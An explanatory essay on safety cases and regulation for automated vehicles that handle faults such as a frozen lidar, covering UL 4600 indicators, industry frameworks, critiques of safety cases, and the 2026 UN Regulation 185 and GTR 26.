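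The second and third subclaims depend on timing. If the last good scan showed 60 m of clear road, the nearest stationary obstacle the van could have missed is 60 m away. At 12 m/s, the van would reach it in 5.0 seconds if nothing intervened, so the fault-tolerant time interval for stationary obstacles is 5.0 seconds.

Noise makes every real scan slightly different, so the monitor raises an alarm after five identical ones, which takes 0.5 seconds. The van needs another 0.5 seconds to choose a response and build up brake pressure. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 3.0 seconds. The case has to show that

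detection + decision + manoeuvre < fault-tolerant time interval

0.5 s + 0.5 s + 3.0 s = 4.0 s < 5.0 s

This leaves a margin of one second. The calculation is conservative because the van covers less ground as it slows down. It travels 12 m before it starts braking and 18 m while braking, so it stops 30 m short of the obstacle.

The result holds only if the last scan showed 60 m of clear road. On a bend with a 30 m view, the interval shrinks to 2.5 seconds and the argument fails, because the van would stop just as it reached the obstacle. The company can repair the argument with a speed limit of 8 m/s, at which the van needs 3.0 seconds in all and has 3.75. The limit then becomes part of the safety case, so the company needs evidence that the van obeys it.

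The safety case needs a different argument for pedestrians. If a woman on the kerb 24 m ahead steps out just after the lidar freezes, the van will reach her in 2.0 seconds, half the time it needs to detect the fault and stop. The case must therefore claim that the van tolerates the frozen lidar, because the cameras and radar still detect her and either can make the van brake. This argument relies more on the sensors being independent. If all their data pass through one network switch and the switch stalls, the cameras and radar freeze along with the lidar.

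Slow faults can't meet such a time limit at all. Suppose the van needs four minutes of driving to notice that a camera has been knocked askew. The company can argue that the error does no harm in the meantime, because the van takes positions from the lidar and uses the cameras only to classify objects. The danger is then that the lidar freezes during those four minutes. If a camera is knocked askew once in 1,000 hours and a lidar freezes once in 10,000, the two coincide at a rate of

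10⁻³ × (4/60) × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

If each van drives 3,000 hours a year, that is about once every 50 years for the whole fleet. A plausible defeater is that one bump against a loading dock could damage both sensors.

If the monitor catches every freeze in 300 tests, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of freezes. The fleet drives 3 million hours a year and should have about 300 freezes in that time, so up to three a year could go undetected. Most of those would probably do no harm, because the road is usually clear and the cameras usually work. With 3,000 tests, also with no misses, the limit would fall to about one undetected freeze every three years. Under UL 4600, the company must decide which limit is good enough and defend its choice.

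### Checking the case in service

The fifth subclaim needs data from vans on the road, for which UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

For the van, one indicator could be the time between the last good scan and the start of braking, with a threshold of 1.0 seconds. Suppose a lidar freezes on an empty street and the van starts braking 1.4 seconds after the last good scan. It still stops in time, but the company learns from the measurement, without a crash, that the claim about the van's reaction time is false. Indicators that give such early warnings are called leading indicators, and those that count crashes and other harm are called lagging indicators. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept a safety case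 that relies on lagging indicators alone.

Another indicator could test the assumption about how often lidars freeze. The fleet drives 250,000 hours a month, so the company expects about 25 freezes. If it records 60, the assumption is wrong, and the estimate of undetected freezes rises from three a year to about seven. The company might then slow the vans down, replace the lidars or take the vans off the road. UL 4600 also requires the company to link each indicator's data to the version of the product that produced them, so it can't present a good record from last year's software as evidence about this year's.

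An indicator that stays within its threshold doesn't prove the claim it supports, because the count leaves out any freeze that the van's monitor misses. Engineers can look for missed freezes afterwards by searching the recordings for identical scans from a van that was moving. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), commissioned by the British government, similarly recommends that testers record a near miss whenever the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian never steps into the road. These detection failures are far more common than collisions, so they reveal a flaw much sooner.

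Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. A collision without any earlier warning from the lower branches of the tree shows that the chosen indicators missed something. If an indicator crosses its threshold again before engineers have finished analysing the first crossing, the team is probably overloaded. If it keeps crossing the threshold after a correction, the correction hasn't worked well enough. By that last test, Waymo would have had to re-examine its school bus remedy within about two weeks. The proposal is sensible, but Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real fleet.

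### What the companies have published

After the crash in Tempe, Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, published a framework for its safety case. Under the claim that its vehicles were acceptably safe to drive on public roads, it set out five goals: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The "fail-safe" goal was that the vehicle is acceptably safe when it has faults and failures. Aurora, which bought the unit in 2021, uses the same five goals. According to slides from Aurora (2024), there are 460 claims in all, including 239 under "proficient" and 45 under "fail-safe".

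A separate goal for failures makes it obvious when a safety case leaves them out, though the number of claims is a poor measure of how thorough they are. But it also splits degraded states awkwardly between two goals. Aurora's "proficient" goal covers normal operation, so it would presumably include a camera blinded by low sun, because nothing has broken. It would also include the tracker in Uber's car, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions as designed. A team that looked for degraded states only under "fail-safe" would miss both.

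Waymo instead sorts its criteria for safe driving behaviour along five dimensions, including how severe the harm could be, whether the car or someone else started the conflict, and whether the driving system is working normally or is degraded. Engineers map each test method onto these dimensions, which shows what the method leaves out. For example, Waymo's main collision-avoidance tests cover only conflicts that other road users start while the driving system is working normally.

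Favarò and colleagues also find it hard to set targets for degraded driving, because there is little human data to compare it with. Waymo judges much of its normal driving against human drivers. Burst tyres affect both people and robotaxis, but human drivers have no equivalent of a failed computer. The comparison with human drivers, Waymo's best evidence of safety, is therefore least useful for the degraded states this safety case has to cover.

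*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new version. The criterion on system safety covers malfunctions, functional insufficiencies, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. Another criterion sets target rates for improper stops and for cars that staff have to retrieve, so it is directly relevant to what a car does after it detects a fault. A safety board combines the results by judgement rather than by formula, and it can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage or a gradual rollout.

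The University of York's guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers a smaller part of the problem in more detail. It explains how to argue that one learned component meets its safety requirements. The argument has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Suppose the component is the van's camera network. The scoping stage would establish that the van relies on this network when the lidar freezes, so the requirements would have to include detecting pedestrians without lidar. Reviewers would then check whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that task, and whether the verification data are separate from the training data.

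AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle. If that analysis leaves out the possibility of a frozen lidar, a developer could complete all six stages without testing the network for it. The HORIBA MIRA report, to which York contributed, applies a very similar process to low-speed automated vehicles and fits it into a safety case for the whole vehicle. It also proposes a minimum equipment list of the parts that must be free of faults in each mode of operation. Under such a list, a van with a frozen lidar might be allowed to drive to the kerb at walking pace but not to start another delivery.

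This public material is almost entirely about methods. Aurora says its framework sets out what the argument must achieve, and each safety case compiles the evidence. Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account a methods paper rather than a results paper, and the 2025 list of criteria omits the numerical targets. An outsider can therefore learn that Waymo has a target for stranded cars, but not what the target is or whether the latest release met it.

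An audit gives some reassurance about the process behind a safety case. Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its safety case programme over several months, including interviews with staff, and found that it followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit examined how Waymo writes and manages its case, and Waymo did not claim in its announcement that TÜV SÜD judged the remaining risk acceptable. Waymo published the announcement in November 2025, the same month it finished correcting the software that had made its cars pass school buses, so a sound process evidently does not catch every fault before release.

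### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that work on it suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the case as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

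A robotaxi company could make a similar mistake if it treated hundreds of millions of miles of driving as proof that a rare sensor fault is harmless. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed calling them "risk cases".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection, which is that anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. An engineer who has to show that the van detects frozen lidars will probably collect tests that the van passes, whereas one who has to make the monitor fail might think of freezing half a scan. She thinks the tree format makes this worse, partly because it treats claims as independent. She has also complained that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make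 systems safer.

Waymo responds by including opposing arguments in the case. Each argument in its tables lists its limitations and counter-arguments, including why the company rejected the alternatives. The team that writes the case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Ratiu and colleagues go further by writing challenge claims, which state how an argument might be wrong, and then looking for evidence that those claims are true. For the van, a challenge claim might be "Some frozen scans go undetected", and the company could ask a team to prove it and give them credit if they succeed.

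This is a good answer if the people involved really try to defeat the argument. If someone adds a counter-argument the day before the review just to dismiss it, the entry only adds paperwork, and outsiders can't tell whether the attempt was real because they don't see the entries. Favarò and colleagues concede that the quality of an argument does not show the quality of the driving system. Leveson's complaint about the lack of empirical evidence also still applies.

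### Unknown kinds of degradation

The first subclaim in the van's case is the weakest, because no one can show that a list of possible failures is complete. Cruise's software had no suitable response to losing track of a person under the car. Presumably the company had not listed that situation, or had given it too low a priority.

Developers can partly avoid the need for a complete list by checking for effects instead of causes. A monitor that compares the van's movement with its wheel speeds can detect a problem whatever its cause, as the check that finally stopped the Cruise car did. Developers can also track how quickly new problems turn up. One of Waymo's twelve criteria is based on how often engineers discover new kinds of situation with a high potential for injury. If they found eight in one quarter and none in the next, fewer common ones probably remain, though this is weak evidence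 about very rare ones. A gradual rollout limits the harm from the remaining problems, but the first few vans will probably drive too little to reveal them.

When an incident reveals a new kind of failure, the structure of a safety case helps engineers find other claims that may have the same weakness. If a van's monitor misses a half-frozen scan, engineers can correct the monitor, then search the tree for every other claim that relies on comparing whole scans or on the same tests. Waymo's school bus fault arose when a change to one module altered the effect of an older rule. A thorough update to the safety case would include a search for other rules that depend on the same predictions. Waymo has publicly described the software correction but not what, if anything, it changed in its safety case.

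### Who pays the assessor

Developers usually choose and pay the people who assess their safety cases. UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee. Torc, another developer of driverless lorries, says it hires a third party to review its arguments and the quality of its evidence, and Waymo used TÜV SÜD. An outside firm depends less on the developer than an employee does, but it may still hope for another contract. Neither arrangement requires the company to publish the assessor's doubts.

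Changing who pays the assessor would not be enough. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, worked for the Ministry of Defence rather than BAE Systems, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. An assessor also needs time, access to the raw evidence and enough expertise to recognise that 300 tests with an unplugged lidar prove very little.

HORIBA MIRA and its partners recommended that manufacturers and operators submit a safety case report to the regulator, which could then scrutinise the argument itself. They proposed a report instead of the full case because they thought the full case might be too large for a regulator to examine.

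## What does the law require of a driving system that fails?

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both require manufacturers to write a safety case that authorities can examine, much as HORIBA MIRA and its partners had recommended. They cover cars, buses and lorries with an automated driving system (ADS), whether or not anyone on board can take over.

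The rules contain few numbers. In March 2026, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring. His remarks appear in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### The same requirements under two agreements

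Countries regulate new vehicles in two main ways. In the EU and Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in if it later finds a problem. WP.29 therefore adopted one set of technical requirements in two legal forms.

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement for countries that approve vehicles in advance. Once one country approves a vehicle, the others that apply the regulation accept the approval. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the US and China, and it has legal force only in countries that write it into their own law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that a country can do this whether or not it approves vehicles in advance.

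The UN added GTR 26 to its register on the day of the vote. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including the US, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, and three abstentions, from Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. A vote in favour commits a government to very little. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, but it can also explain in writing why it can't.

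Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. It won't bind a country that objects or gives notice that it doesn't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a different expected date, about a month after the vote.

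### What the vehicle has to do

The rules cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. They distinguish features that need a fallback user, who takes over on request, from features that don't. If the fallback user doesn't respond to a request, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition (MRC).

Manufacturers must explain how each feature responds to failures. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists the kinds of response: a fallback mode, redundancy, diverse systems, or the removal of some automated functions. For example, the company with the freezing lidars would have to state that its vans rely on cameras and radar after a lidar freezes, and specify which manoeuvres they stop performing.

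The rules set out when a vehicle must seek an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The examples of acceptable stopping places range from the nearest parking spot to the lane the vehicle was already in. By that description, the Baidu robotaxis that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads probably all reached an MRC.

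SAE International, which also took part in the drafting, proposed guidance in April 2026 that is a little stricter about location. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance says a feature that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. But the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location. In September, a British paper still listed the definition of an MRC, and the duties that apply after one is reached, as open questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

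The draft was more definite about collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and ADS developers in the US, quotes it as requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". That rule would have prohibited the Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull over in 2023. The Alliance objects that in many places nobody with that authority will arrive soon. This is a fair objection for a car with a scraped door in a tunnel, but a half-hour wait there is a smaller harm than the one the requirement prevents.

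Handing control to a person is another weak point. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to replace the test of whether the user is touching the steering wheel. Under their proposals, the user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transition. The ADS could also take back control if the person was not driving safely. This would help when a startled driver takes hold of the wheel too soon.

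Britain has also suggested that the drafting group consider requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Some Waymo cars were in this situation during the San Francisco blackout.

### When does a bad stop have to be reported?

Once vehicles are in use, their manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on broader trends. Reportable occurrences include an ADS's failure to achieve an MRC when one is necessary, though the drafters disagreed about what this covers.

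In April 2026, SAE proposed guidance that kept a list of four situations in which such a failure should be reported. The reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, was that the regulation does not require a report if the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) in an unsafe place, or if it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

Suppose one robotaxi tries to stop after a computer fault but rolls slowly into an empty car park, where a member of staff halts it. Another stops as designed, but just beyond a bend on a fast road, where a lorry misses it by a metre. Only the first failed to achieve an MRC, so on SAE's reading only the first is reportable under this item. A fleet could make a thousand stops like the second and still report no failures under it.

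SAE has a reasonable legal argument. If companies had to report "unsafe" stopping places without a definition, a cautious company might report every stop in a lane while a less cautious one reported none, and nobody could compare their figures. But a definition could use the road's speed limit, how far away approaching drivers can see the vehicle, and how long it stays there.

Other reporting duties will cover some of these stops. A crash into the stationary car may be reportable if someone needs medical attention or a vehicle has to be towed away. One proposal for the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs, also covers degradations that reduce a feature's ability to drive within its ODD and arise from events that present an unreasonable safety risk. Under that proposal, a manufacturer might have to report that its cars kept stopping beyond bends because of a faulty sensor, though the wording is loose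 enough that it could argue the degradation was acceptable.

The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so the missing duty to report unsafe stops has to come from an amendment to the regulation. The latest draft of the guidance, dated 13 November 2026, went to WP.29's November session for consideration. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adoption. Amendments will take longer, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

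### Audits and recordings

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding, assessing and correcting hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. The manufacturer must also use simulation, track tests and road tests to show in a safety case that a particular feature is free of unreasonable risk.

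According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, authorities can examine this evidence and ask for demonstrations or further tests. A manufacturer that relies on simulation also has to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits, so the authority should learn from the manufacturer if a simulator can't reproduce glare on a dirty lens.

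Each vehicle must carry a data recorder. Investigators must be able to read it through an electronic interface, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data. The final text requires images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In the Uber crash in Tempe, that window would have included the moment radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact.

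Fourteen seconds of images is too short to show some failures of memory. If an officer signals a car to stop and the car drives into another vehicle ten seconds later, the images begin three seconds after the signal, so they miss it. Images also don't show the car's internal state, so investigators would need the software's logs too, as in the Waymo case from May 2026.

### The EU, Britain and China

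The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities in the EU approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Unlike the UN rules, the original text included a number for overall risk, an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though a manufacturer could justify a different measure.

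Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires safety principles that hold approved vehicles to a standard at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and it makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities, or gives them false information, can commit a criminal offence. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

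China is preparing its own mandatory standard. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese draft described in the 凤凰网 column already covers failures of remote help, while the UN group is still discussing whether to write requirements on this.

### The United States

The US voted for GTR 26, but Sidley's lawyers think it "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective and specific, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. The UN benchmark, "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", does not meet that requirement.

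No US federal standard sets performance requirements for an automated driving system as a whole, so regulators mainly act after something has gone wrong. Companies have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. Cruise and Waymo recalled cars under these rules, but only after the cars had driven dangerously on public roads.

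The crash reports also contain little information about the vehicle's internal state. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants each one to record whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the vehicle had started to seek an MRC and whether a remote worker was involved. It also wants companies to report their mileage. In 2026, however, the agency asked to renew the reporting programme for three years with fewer requirements, to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information.

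Congress is considering several proposals. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over autonomous vehicles and replace much of the current mix of state rules. The BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for automated lorries. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

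### Would a fixed pass mark be better?

The main advantage of audits and safety cases is that they can stay current as the software changes. If an authority took three months to run a fixed set of tests on a car, and the company released a new version every quarter, the certificate would always apply to the previous version. An approved safety management system covers the process that produces each version, and the manufacturer has to keep the safety case valid with each change. Developers can also train a network on any test they know in advance, so its score may be a poor measure of how it drives elsewhere.

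A pass mark for overall risk would be hard to verify because of the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death, which the fleet of 1,000 delivery vans would need ten years to complete. The EU's figure is therefore useful mainly as a target for the manufacturer's safety argument.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports both complain that the human benchmark lacks objective criteria. The Alliance supports the global rule overall, but fears that manufacturers won't know when they have done enough testing. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment, safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations". Both have a point, because people could apply the benchmark to the same car and reach different conclusions.

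The British delegation proposed guidance that would let manufacturers apply the benchmark in different ways, for instance by comparing the vehicle with a reference driver or by assessing its behaviour. Suppose a car passes a bus stop at 12 m/s and a child steps out 20 m ahead. A reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² would hit the child at about 7 m/s. A car that hits the child at 6 m/s has done better than that driver. But an assessor who looks at behaviour might fail the same car because, unlike a careful person, it did not slow down when it first detected children at the kerb.

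Comparing a driving system with a human driver is least useful when the system is degraded, and simple pass/fail tests would work better in those cases. A regulator could require a car to detect a completely blocked front camera within one second, or to switch on its hazard lights whenever it stops in a live lane, and a technician could test both in an afternoon. UN Regulation No. 157 already contains requirements of this kind for automated lane keeping. Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a vehicle was safe, since it could still miss a pedestrian in glare, but the tests would give authorities a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how persuasively a company argues for its vehicle's safety.

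The chosen approach also requires a lot of work from the people who judge the cases. If an assessor spent four hours on each of the 460 claims in Aurora's framework, one review would take 1,840 hours, or about a year. Four full reviews a year would occupy four full-time assessors for a single manufacturer, so authorities will have to concentrate on what has changed. They will depend on the manufacturer to identify the changes that matter, which is hard, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

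Few authorities have staff who can question a claim about a neural network's training data, and this shortage matters more when countries recognize each other's approvals. At the January 2026 session, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that merely accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. That is sensible because it avoids repeating the same review in dozens of countries, but a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority and use its approval in all the others.

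End-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, will be the hardest case for the approach. In October 2026, Japan told the drafting group that such systems raise concerns about understanding their decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. The last concern directly affects the legal scheme because the manufacturer is supposed to investigate occurrences and correct their causes. If its engineers can't establish why the car moved off, they can retrain the network and observe that the car no longer does so in the same scene, but they can't show the authority that they have removed the cause. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

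Monitoring in service can make up for part of this, if the indicators are good. In October, the European Commission presented research on possible early-warning indicators, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If a crash and a sample of normal driving were compared by distance to the vehicle ahead, the crash would rank as riskier about 88% of the time. But this indicator measures only that distance, so a van with a frozen lidar on an empty street would score as perfectly safe.
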